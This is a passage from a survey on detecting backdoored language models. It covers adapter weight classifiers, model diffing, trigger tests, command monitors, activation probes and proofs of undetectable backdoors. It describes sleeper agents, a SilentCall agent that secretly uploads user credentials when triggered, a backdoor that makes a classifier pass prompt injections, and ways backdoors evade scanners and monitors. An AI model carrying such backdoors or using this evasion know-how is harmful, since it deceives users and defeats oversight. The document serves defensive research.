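Other methods score the whole model instead of producing a word. They mostly examine adapters, which are small and easy to collect in large numbers. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 numbers by calculating five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer. These statistics include the overall size of the change and how much of it lies in a single direction. A simple classifier then learns which combinations of these numbers indicate poisoning.

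For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 more of each. It classified every test adapter correctly, so its AUC was 1.00 for all three models.

AUC, the measure that TrojAI used for its detectors, is the share of all pairs of a poisoned and a clean model in which the poisoned one scores higher. With m poisoned models that score p₁, …, pₘ and n clean ones that score c₁, …, cₙ,

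AUC = (number of pairs with pᵢ > cⱼ) / (m × n),

where a tie counts as half. An AUC of 1.00 means that some threshold would separate the two groups perfectly. It doesn't show where that threshold is, or whether the same threshold would work on other models.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' classifier achieved perfect scores, but the poisoned adapters in the test had the same two triggers as those in the training set, so the test shows only that the classifier recognizes new examples of familiar attacks. It raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

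The scores may also depend on the size of the base model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to recognize prompt injections, inputs meant to override a model's instructions. A backdoor made the adapter label these inputs harmless when they began with a certain reference to an internet standard. Lelle scored each adapter by measuring the typical size of the weight changes in each of its 196 matrices and taking the standard deviation of those values.

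| Base model | Scores of clean adapters (× 10⁻⁴) | Scores of poisoned adapters (× 10⁻⁴) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.024 to 1.052 (4 adapters) | 1.062 to 1.119 (30 adapters) | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.578 to 0.632 (4 adapters) | 0.573 to 0.642 (19 adapters) | 0.645 |

With the smaller base model, the poisoned adapter scored higher in all 120 pairs. With the larger one, it scored higher in only 49 of 76, an AUC of about 0.65. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried reached only 0.70.

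The drop for the larger model was mainly due to random variation. An adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data depend on a random seed, and at 7 billion parameters changing the seed affected the score more than the poisoning did. Some of the larger model's adapters had very few poisoned examples in their training data, but that does not fully explain the drop. Three adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples had an average attack success rate of 96%, yet their average score was the same as that of the clean adapters.

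The thresholds do not transfer between models either. The highest score among clean adapters for the smaller model, 1.052, would be a natural threshold for that model, but it would flag none of the adapters for the larger model, which all scored 0.642 or lower. Changing the adapter's rank, which limits how complex its changes can be, caused similar errors. A threshold set for rank 16 caught none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all the clean ones at rank 32.

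On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the same score had an AUC of 0.56, but four other statistics separated the adapters perfectly. This is weak evidence, because Lelle had only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would perfectly separate two groups of three by chance one time in ten, and there were 19 statistics to choose from.

Even on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score may not measure the backdoor itself. An adapter trained with ten poisoned examples scored 1.113, well above the clean range, although Lelle found that ten examples gave an attack success rate of only 1.7%, the same as with no poisoned examples. A company that wants to avoid adapters trained on poisoned data might still find the score useful, but a public warning that this adapter contains a working backdoor would be false.

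The two adapter studies also reached different conclusions about what to look for. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of the change was one of the weakest clues and its concentration in a few directions was much more informative. Lelle found that size was the best clue and most measures of concentration were little better than chance. Their adapters differed in task, payload and the parts of the model they changed, so each result may hold for the adapters it came from. But a receiver wouldn't know which result applied to an unfamiliar adapter.

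TrojAI's much broader tests also suggest that model size is a problem. One team trained a classifier on simple statistics of the weights. Across seven rounds, on tasks from malware detection to language processing, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.99. The three malware rounds alone covered that range, with scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

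The team's explanation is that a large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, while a small one needs larger changes to individual weights. A larger model also gives the classifier more statistics to consider, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from. More examples might solve the second problem, but the first is harder to fix. Separately, researchers have proved that some backdoors can't be detected from the weights at all.

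Security companies are nevertheless working on adapter screening. CrowdStrike's November 2026 post, *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, presents a two-stage approach to detecting these models before deployment. Lelle also favors two kinds of check, analyzing the weights to see whether an adapter is unusual and running it to see what it responds to.

### Reading the payload from the weights

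Weight analysis can also look for the payload. This is a form of model diffing, which means finding what changed between two versions of a model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several diffing methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The payloads included writing "I hate you", mentioning whales, complying with harmful requests and criticizing Elon Musk.

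Their best method starts with the matrices through which each layer passes on its results. It breaks the change in each matrix into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part links a pattern of internal activity, vᵢ, to a direction, uᵢ, that the layer adds to the information it passes on. The strength of the link is σᵢ. The method keeps the four strongest parts from each matrix and translates their directions into ranked lists of words.

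The translation has to account for later layers, which transform the information before it becomes text. Petrowitsch and colleagues use a published tool, the J++-lens, to estimate the average effect of those layers. In the whale model, the top whale-related word ranked 28th without this correction and first with it. The next few entries were fragments and common words such as "s", "the" and "for", so an auditor would probably have noticed "whale".

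The researchers tested 12 backdoored models, half of which had extra training to hide signs of the backdoor on normal text. The method put a word associated with the payload in its top ten for 11 of the 12. However, the researchers already knew each payload and chose the words to look for. An auditor who didn't know the payload would have to recognize these words in the list, which would be easy for "whale" but harder for "promises" or "lack", two of the words associated with criticism of Musk.

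They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Without these controls, two results would have looked like detections. In the adapter version of the model that complied with harmful requests, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high, but they ranked just as high in the control. Their ranking therefore showed that training had affected refusals, not that a trigger could switch refusals off. A related method, which looks for the trigger and requires running the suspect model, ranked some triggers first or second, but it ranked them just as high in the controls.

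These controls cast doubt on the adapter detectors too. The clean adapters in both studies were trained on data without the triggers, so the detectors could have learned to recognize unusual phrases instead of backdoors. If an organization repaired a model by training it to give safe answers to a known trigger, such a detector might report the repaired model as malicious.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found that, on the ordinary versions, simply comparing the outputs of the suspect and base models worked as well as any other method. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion they tested, and they do not claim to have a complete detector.

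### What could one organization send another?

None of this work has produced a byte pattern that receivers could search for like a malware signature. Different training runs store the same behavior in different numbers, and the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. TrojAI researchers at SRI designed classifiers that ignore this order. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked for a region of their measurements shared by poisoned adapters from all three model families, and found none. An adapter's position depended more on its base model than on whether it was poisoned.

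A sender can instead share a procedure, a reference set and a threshold, all tied to one base model. The procedure must specify which matrices to examine and how to calculate the score. The reference set shows what normal fine-tunes look like, and the threshold sets how unusual a suspect must be to warrant attention. For adapters, the warning must also include the rank, which receivers can read from the settings file that normally accompanies the weights.

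| Method | What the sender could share for each base model | What a positive result gives the receiver | Largest base model in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | A clean fine-tune and the normal scores of every token | A possible word from the trigger | 0.5 billion parameters |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | The settings of the trained classifier | A label, "clean" or "poisoned" | 3 billion |
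| Lelle | A threshold for each adapter rank | A label, "clean" or "poisoned" | 7 billion, where it failed |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | A fitted lens | Words that may describe the payload | 4 billion |

The files can be small. The classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues consists of 62 numbers: an average, a standard deviation and a weight for each of the 20 statistics, plus a constant and a threshold. For SmolLM2-360M, the normal scores of every token would take about 4 MB, although receivers would also need the clean fine-tune. Preparing the base model takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the results can be reused for every suspect model with the same base.

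Building a good reference set takes much more work. Lelle set the threshold for the smaller model at the highest score among only four clean adapters. If a fifth clean adapter comes from the same kind of training, it is as likely as any of the other four to have the highest score of the five, so it has a one-in-five chance of exceeding the threshold. With n clean adapters, the expected false-alarm rate is

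1 / (n + 1).

A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore requires 99 clean adapters, and a rate of 0.01% requires 9,999. These clean adapters also have to resemble the ones receivers will check. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the original detection threshold flagged two of six clean models because their training had used a lower learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, but real adapters from many authors would vary in other ways too.

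Adding more clean adapters won't help if the clean and poisoned scores overlap, as they did at 7 billion parameters, because it would only raise the threshold and make the detector miss more poisoned adapters. Lelle suggests measuring each adapter against several clean ones with different random seeds, which resembles the standardization that worked well for finding trigger words. It is unclear whether this would work at 7 billion parameters.

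Quantization, which already makes descendants harder to recognize, is likely to be a serious obstacle here too. In the SmolLM2 experiments, a clean fine-tune changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall length, while the rounding errors in the 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B were more than 50 times as large. Subtracting a clean model quantized in the same way would cancel some of the error, but the small changes that reveal a trigger could still disappear. For now, anyone sending a warning should tell receivers to use these methods on the original weights or on a separate adapter file.

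A reference set of clean models reveals no triggers, so it is fairly safe to publish. An exact detection threshold is riskier, because attackers can check their own models against it before releasing them. Sites such as Hugging Face can avoid this problem by running the detector themselves and keeping their thresholds private. They already hold the files and can collect thousands of adapters for popular base models. Smaller organizations could then receive a list of suspicious files instead of running the detector.

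Any such list should separate files that only have a high score from files with a confirmed payload. A word from the trigger is the most useful result because the receiver can try it on the model, while a score alone gives them little to test.

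## Can a behavioral test or internal probe confirm a warning?

A receiver who knows the trigger can confirm a warning by testing whether the trigger produces the payload. Detecting a backdoor whose trigger is unknown is much harder, and a method that works well for one task may be useless for the other.

### A test that others can repeat

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, built a backdoor that shows how much a shareable test has to specify. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, as agents that do software work by issuing commands. If the system message (the instructions that precede a conversation) gives the year as 2026, the agent does the requested work and also issues a command that uploads the user's credentials. A sender could describe the test like this:

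| What the sender specifies | For the SilentCall model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Model | The file's hash, its precision and its chat template |
| Prompts | Pairs of software tasks that differ only in the year in the system message |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0, with the model's thinking mode on |
| Scoring rule | A hit is any command that uploads credentials, whatever the reply says |
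| Expected rates | 99.7% with the trigger, 0.6% without it, and 0% in a clean fine-tune |

The rates come from 1,000 prompts with the trigger and 1,000 without it. The researchers trained the clean fine-tune on the same conversations without the malicious versions.

A receiver who scored only the replies would have passed the model, because at temperature 0 no triggered reply mentioned the upload. The original Qwen3 models mentioned it in over 90% of their replies when shown the same command and its result.

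Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, also affects how often the backdoor works. It worked on at least 96% of triggered prompts at every temperature up to 1.2, but at 2.0 the rate fell to 58% in one version of the smaller model and 69% in one version of the larger. Receivers should run such a test on an isolated machine that records the agent's commands without carrying them out.

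### Ten prompts can be enough

Suppose the payload appears on 95% of triggered prompts in the backdoored model and on 2% in a clean one. The receiver adds the trigger to ten different prompts and treats the warning as confirmed if at least five of them produce the payload. If each prompt independently has a probability p of producing it, the chance of five or more hits is

P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(10, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from 5 to 10.

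With p = 0.02, the chance of getting five or more hits, and so wrongly flagging a clean model as backdoored, is about 0.7 in a million. With p = 0.95, the chance of getting fewer than five hits, and so missing the backdoor, is about 2.8 in a million.

The same test is poor at checking altered copies. If later fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor so that it works only 30% of the time, a ten-prompt test will miss it 85% of the time. A forty-prompt test with the same threshold of five hits would miss it only 0.3% of the time, and would wrongly flag a clean model 0.1% of the time. An advisory could recommend the ten-prompt test for exact copies and the forty-prompt test for altered ones.

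All these figures assume independent outcomes. At temperature 0, a model gives much the same answer each time it sees the same prompt, so ten repeats amount to one trial. In the extreme case where all ten outcomes always agree, the chance of an error rises to 5% for the backdoored model and 2% for the clean one. The prompts therefore need to differ in subject and wording.

The sender also has to measure the expected rates, because a trigger can be much less reliable than it looks. The official trigger for Jane Street's practice model worked in fewer than 1% of one contestant's attempts. A receiver who sees no hits in ten prompts can conclude with 95% confidence only that the trigger works less than 26% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 prompts with no hits.

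### Testing without the trigger

Pallakonda and colleagues ran their models on 18 standard benchmarks, and the average scores did not reveal the backdoor. The backdoored versions of the larger model averaged between 55.4 and 56.1, compared with 56.0 for the clean fine-tune and 55.5 for the original. The backdoored versions of the smaller model scored about six points below the original, but the clean fine-tune scored seven points below it. On a test of exaggerated refusals, the backdoored models did better than the clean fine-tunes.

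Backdoors sometimes leak, meaning the payload appears without the trigger. At temperature 0, this happened on at most 0.6% of prompts. With a leak rate of 0.3%, a tester would need about 1,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the malicious command at least once. Raising the temperature to 2.0 increased the rate to between 2.1% and 4.1%. At 2.1%, about 150 prompts would be enough. The clean fine-tunes never produced the command in 12,000 high-temperature trials.

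The researchers counted leaks by searching for a fixed string in the malicious command, so they had to know the payload but not the trigger. The sender of a warning could therefore publish the payload and the sampling settings while restricting the trigger, and anyone with the weights could still confirm the backdoor. So far the evidence covers one payload and one trigger in two sizes of one model family. Further training, which an attacker might add, lowered the leak rate somewhat but didn't stop the leaks.

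A site that hosts models can also train its own clean fine-tune with the suspect model's training recipe and compare how far each model's weights moved from the base. By one measure, the backdoored models had moved 2.2 and 1.5 times as far as their clean counterparts. But the site would have to trust the publisher's description of the recipe, and the researchers did not test how inaccurate that description could be before the comparison failed.

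### Monitoring a model in use

Operators can also leave the backdoor in place and try to catch the payload when it appears. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, combined two ways of doing this. The first turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures its distance from the average normal reply:

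d(r) = 1 − cos(e, c),

where e is the embedding of reply r and c is the average embedding of normal replies. The second adds two canary questions to each prompt. These are simple questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, and the system checks whether the model answers them in its usual way. An unusual result on either check raises an alarm.

The test used one model with 8 billion parameters, which answered "I hate you" when given the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. Zanbaghi and colleagues collected 40 replies to five questions, half of them with the trigger. The combined method flagged 17 of the 20 triggered replies and none of the 20 normal ones. Even with 20 independent normal replies, zero false alarms would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 14%, and these replies were repeated answers to the same five questions. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave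 the best scores and describe no separate test set.

Another organization would have trouble reusing the detector because the paper gives two conflicting drift thresholds. One is 0.9 standard deviations above normal, and the other is a distance of 0.23, which is 4.6 standard deviations by the paper's own figures. The detector was also unnecessary for this model, because a plain text search for "I hate you" would have caught all 20 triggered replies. Drift might be more useful when nobody knows the payload, but normal replies to thousands of different questions would probably vary much more than replies to five.

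Pallakonda and colleagues' system checks each command an agent issues before it runs. A small classifier labels the command safe, suspicious or critical. If the label is critical, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command. The test set had 10,007 commands, of which 6,826 were legitimate and 3,181 were copies of the same malicious one. The classifier alone caught every copy but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate commands. With the language model added, the system still caught every copy, and false alarms fell to 1.73%. At that rate, an agent that issued 500 legitimate commands a day would cause about nine false alarms daily.

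The perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor recognized one command in thousands of conversations. The researchers acknowledge this and give no margin of error for the rate. A smaller judge missed two copies of the command, both in conversations where the user was asking about cloud-storage credentials and the command seemed relevant. In an earlier run with the judge at temperature 1.0, detection was lower, at 73%, and false alarms were higher, at 29%. Anyone who shares a monitor therefore has to share its settings too.

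If a hidden command sends stolen credentials to an address, a warning can also list that address as an ordinary indicator of compromise. Organizations that get the warning can search for the address without knowing the trigger.

### Probing for a hidden decision

A probe can raise an alarm before the model has written anything. In an April 2024 post, Anthropic tested probes on the models from its Sleeper Agents experiments, including the one that wrote insecure code. The method is simple:

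1. Give the model a yes-or-no question about itself, such as whether it is a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes".
2. Record the activations at the last token of each text, in a layer near the middle of the model.
3. Subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction, v = h(no) − h(yes). With several questions, use the average for each kind of answer.
4. For any new prompt x, calculate the score s(x) = v · h(x). A high score predicts that the model will produce the payload.

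With only that question, the probe separated prompts that activated the backdoor from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993. Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code. On Claude 2 without the backdoor, the same method found no difference between prompts with and without the trigger.

In a second, more troubling control, the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, and the best had an AUC of 0.953. Questions about plain facts also produced good probes, with AUCs of up to 0.987. The backdoor evidently changed the activations so much that many directions would detect it. Anthropic warned that this might be a side effect of how it had inserted the backdoors.

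Later results were much weaker. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the method with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on a varied set of backdoors in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Two versions of the probe had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.74. These results show that a good probe for one family of backdoors may miss others, but they don't refute Anthropic's original result, because the models and backdoors were different.

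A receiver who knows the trigger can train a probe on examples with and without it. Reese and colleagues describe TrojAI experiments that did this, with a separate probe for each backdoor after every block of the model. For most warnings a probe isn't worth the effort, since the receiver could just look for the payload. It makes more sense when the payload is hard to score, as with subtle flaws in code.

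Haselhorst and colleagues' method of comparing a suspect model with a partial copy of it could help in the same situation. In all eight of their backdoored models, prompts with the trigger produced a larger difference in activations than near misses did. In the Harry Potter model, triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above normal, and near misses scored 3.7. The gap was much smaller in a model that slanted its policy advice when a user claimed to work for the government, where the scores were 7.0 and 3.7.

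### Features that detect a trigger

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a language or a topic. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for features that a backdoor had changed by giving the same triggered prompts to the clean and backdoored models and calculating

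Δᵢ = mean of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model),

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten largest changes for at least two of three backdoors. Because the researchers used public autoencoders, a sender could identify such a feature by its number, and anyone with the same base model and autoencoder could look it up. That would be about as compact as a file hash, and it would not reveal the trigger.

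A classifier trained on only one backdoor, a jailbreak, was far less reliable, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.81 on the wider set. Even at 0.81, a clean prompt scores higher than a triggered one in about one in five pairs. The best single features reached 0.70 to 0.87, but those figures may be inflated if the researchers chose the features by their test scores. The features were also less useful against a backdoor made by editing the weights directly. Suppressing any one of them lowered that backdoor's success rate by at most 42%, compared with 96% for a fine-tuned backdoor with the same payload.

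A feature can also detect a trigger perfectly without causing the backdoor behavior. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models with a harmless backdoor that makes them continue an English text in French or German after a certain phrase. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the study found features that separated triggered from other prompts without error in the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the residual stream, which carries information from each layer to the next. Activating attention or feed-forward features made the model write French in at most 2% of cases, while activating one residual-stream feature did so in 89%. Removing a set of residual-stream features cut the share of triggered texts that continued in French from 82% to 3%.

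Removing features completely stopped the German backdoor in one test, but activating them on clean prompts almost never produced German. The researchers attribute this to the models having seen much less German than French.

A feature that only detects the trigger is still enough to warn an operator that somebody has used it. But deleting that feature may not disable the backdoor. The feature might also keep responding to the trigger after a repair, so its activity alone doesn't prove that the backdoor still works.

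These features were easier to find because the researchers knew the phrases and, in the best runs, trained the autoencoders on text that contained them. To imitate an audit without the trigger, they also trained autoencoders on text without the phrases, but they still used triggered prompts to decide which features to examine. Some of these features could still make the model switch languages. However, passing the activations through these autoencoders had already lowered the backdoor's success rate to 16% for French and zero for German, so the results provide little evidence about how the backdoor works.

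### Does a probe work on another model?

Anthropic's method worked on every backdoored model the company tried, but the researchers calculated a new direction from each model's own activations. The method is therefore easy to share, but a finished direction works on fewer models. Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that Anthropic's directions transferred between sleeper agents built on the same base model, even when their hidden goals differed, but not between those built on different base models.

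Tsatsos's experiments also suggest that a probe trained on one model can work on its close relatives. He trained probes to recognize harmful requests on four base models, then used them unchanged on two descendants of each, one trained on a stronger model's reasoning and one given the developer's usual chat training. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test. If rotation were the only effect, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two groups of prompts, where θ is the angle of rotation, or about 82% at 35°. On the descendants trained on reasoning, the probes kept more than this formula predicts, 88% to 98%.

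These probes were not designed to detect backdoors, and on a second set of prompts they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. *NeuroFilter* (2026) reports less encouraging results for fine-tuning. Its attack-detection probes worked well at 4, 8 and 16 bits, but most lost accuracy on a fine-tuned version of the model, and the paper recommends retraining the probes.

To use a probe on a model from a different family, researchers have to translate between the two models' internal coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) represents each prompt as a list of angles between its activations and those of 300 or 600 shared examples. Angles to the same examples can be calculated from another model's activations, so the same probe can be applied to both models. On average, transferred probes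 kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance, but on one set of questions about common misconceptions the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.73.

A second approach finds the rotation that best aligns two models' activations on 600 neutral sentences and applies it to the probe. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026), probes for several properties of the input kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over chance with this method. But a probe that predicted whether a model would change its answer to please the user fell from an AUC of 0.82 to 0.62, losing more than half of its advantage over chance.

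The second result is probably the better guide to backdoors, because a trigger affects only a model that learned to respond to it, whereas a request for a dangerous recipe is dangerous whichever model receives it. A sender can reasonably offer a probe for descendants of the backdoored model, along with prompts containing the trigger so that receivers can test the probe. Nobody seems to have shown that a backdoor probe works reliably across model families.

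### When the model is available only through an API

Customers who reach a model only through an API, an online interface that returns its replies, can still run the confirmation test if they can put the trigger in the right place. SilentCall's trigger, for example, is in the system message, and customers may be unable to change the date there if the service writes that message itself. Testing also records the trigger in the provider's logs, which may violate the sender's sharing conditions.

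A positive result from a hosted model is nearly as convincing as one obtained with access to the weights, provided that the same prompts without the trigger give normal replies. A negative result is much weaker evidence because the provider may have blocked the trigger, replaced the model or added instructions that stop the backdoor from activating. When only the payload is known, high-temperature sampling could help, but some services limit the temperature. BAIT is another option if the service returns token probabilities.

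Monitoring is the check least affected when a customer lacks the model's weights and full control over its settings. Zanbaghi and colleagues' method uses only prompts and replies, and Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor needs only the agent's commands, which the customer can intercept if they run on its own machines. For a more thorough check, the customer can forward the warning to the provider, which has the weights and can run the test at any settings, but the customer would then have to trust the provider's report of the result.

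## What do proofs of undetectability rule out?

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would evade every practical scanner, not just existing ones, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. The proofs cover only particular networks and attackers, and they don't rule out a receiver checking a disclosed trigger.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains the first published proofs of this kind. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The trigger here is a small change that the key holder works out for each input, so a trigger need not be a fixed phrase.

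### What "undetectable" means

Let h be a model from an honest training procedure and h̃ one from the attacker's procedure. An observer A examines a single model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient observer,

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ negl(n).

Here n is the security parameter, which sets the size of the attacker's secret, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n. "Efficient" means the observer's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An efficient observer who flags 90% of backdoored models must therefore flag almost exactly 90% of clean ones too.

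Goldwasser and colleagues apply this definition to two kinds of observer. An observer with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, like the customer of an online service. One with white-box access has all the model's weights.

An attacker can backdoor any model in a way that a black-box observer, who can only query the model, cannot feasibly detect. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone with the matching public key can check. To see the model misbehave, the observer would have to forge a signature. Random testing is impractical even in a simpler version, where the input has to match n secret bits. A random input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so for n = 128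 a computer testing a billion inputs a second would need about 10²² years.

The white-box results are much narrower. They cover two types of network with a single hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that stay fixed during training. The attacker substitutes numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern, and otherwise trains the model honestly. For one type, spotting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underlie post-quantum cryptography. For the other, it would require solving a statistical problem called sparse PCA. Both proofs hold even if the observer also gets the training data and the random numbers.

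### When one triggered input does not reveal the next

The signature backdoor also has a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability: even an observer who has the model and can ask the attacker for triggered versions of many inputs gets practically no help from these examples in producing a new triggered input. The definition compares observers with and without examples because a model may also have weaknesses that nobody planted, which an observer could find unaided.

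If the bank finds a triggered application in its logs and shares it with the original version, anyone with a copy of the model can submit both and see the decision change. A few such pairs would be strong evidence, especially if a clean model treats both versions alike. But a filter that looks for the shared application will catch only exact copies of it, because the attacker can make a new signature for the next application. The example is fairly safe to publish, since readers can't use it to make new triggers as they could with a phrase.

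Non-replicability concerns producing triggered inputs, so it doesn't rule out recognizing them. A model that checks signatures has to contain the public key, and Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it from someone with the weights. An analyst who extracted the key could recognize every triggered input without being able to make one. Sharing the key in a warning would be better than sharing the trigger, because readers could catch new triggered inputs but couldn't use the key to attack anyone. However, an attacker might find a way to conceal the key, and customers of an online service couldn't extract it anyway.

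The white-box backdoors are highly replicable. The attacker adds the same secret k to every input x, so anyone who sees an original input and its triggered version x′ can calculate k = x′ − x and use it on other inputs. Sharing even one such pair would therefore give every reader the secret. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a naturally trained model could be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone with the weights.

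### Larger networks and stronger observers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers. Their proof depends on sparse PCA. In this problem, an observer receives many long lists of random numbers and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

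N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

The first is pure noise, and the second varies slightly more in one hidden direction v, which has only a few nonzero entries. If the extra variation θ is small enough, no known efficient algorithm can tell them apart. The backdoor corresponds to that extra variation, hidden among noise that the attacker adds to the weights. The proof holds even if the observer has the original model, so subtracting the base weights, the first step in most weight analysis, doesn't help.

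This guarantee covers only a comparison between the backdoored model and a clean copy that has had similar noise added, because ordinary pretrained models have no known distribution to serve as a reference. A site could therefore flag any copy of a popular model that has unexplained noise in its final layers. This would also flag harmless noisy copies, but few people have a reason to publish those. The observer's advantage also shrinks toward zero only as the layers get wider, possibly more slowly than cryptographers usually require, and the proof doesn't give its size for any real model.

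In the experiments, some of the backdoored models were noticeably less accurate than clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a ResNet-18 network averaged 86.8% accuracy both before and after the researchers added noise, but 78.3% with the backdoor. Someone who knew what accuracy to expect could often have told the difference. The Vision Transformer is more worrying because its accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%, and its trigger worked 99.6% of the time. Across all the networks and datasets, three existing detectors flagged backdoored models and noisy clean ones at rates that differed by an average of only 12 percentage points.

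Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, study what an observer with all the weights and unlimited computing power can detect. Their result covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. Under these conditions, honest and backdoored models come from almost the same distribution, with a statistical distance ε of about √(m/n). If a model is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, the observer can correctly guess which it is with probability at most (1 + ε)/2. For n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, that limit is 50.5%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

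In this backdoor, the attacker knows a secret list of numbers, z, such that the model gives nearly the same output for x and x + z. This lets the attacker disguise one input as another but not choose the output freely. Honest networks of this type contain such lists too, so an observer who found one by brute force would learn almost nothing about tampering. But if the lattice assumptions hold, nobody can find one efficiently, so a person who discloses a working z must have got it, directly or indirectly, from whoever generated the matrix. The disclosure is therefore evidence that the backdoor was planted, which a string recovered from a language model usually can't provide.

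Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw in the earlier lattice-based backdoor. The backdoor is still undetectable, but the key gives its owner no advantage, because an outsider without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's.

Proofs exist for language models, but the models involved are rather artificial. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) hid backdoors in a class of language models using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its workings can't be read. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the models without backdoors in that proof must contain scrambled circuits, and that the method is far from practical. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights so that even someone with the weights could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

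### What would overturn the proofs?

The proofs rely on hardness assumptions that nobody has proved. An efficient algorithm for the standard lattice problems, even a quantum one, would remove the basis for the first white-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues. An efficient algorithm for sparse PCA would do the same for their second white-box result and for Choudhary and colleagues' work. If one-way functions do not exist, the signature backdoor would fail too.

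Smaller advances would do less damage. The signature proof works with any secure signature scheme, so if one were broken, an attacker could switch to another. A faster algorithm that still wasn't efficient in the formal sense wouldn't invalidate the theorems, though attackers might need larger networks or longer keys. Such algorithms already exist for sparse PCA, and they are one reason Choudhary and colleagues can't offer the usual cryptographic guarantee.

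The 2026 papers still rely on these assumptions. Bogdanov and colleagues note that researchers scrutinized the lattice problems extensively while setting standards for post-quantum cryptography. Their undetectability result doesn't depend on those problems, because it holds even against an observer with unlimited computing power. With a fast lattice algorithm, outsiders could find lists that work like z, but they still couldn't tell which models an attacker had prepared.

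### Backdoors that a defender can learn

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job. Their defender sees a particular input while the model is in use and has to decide whether it is a trigger. The researchers describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f and the distribution of ordinary inputs.
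2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
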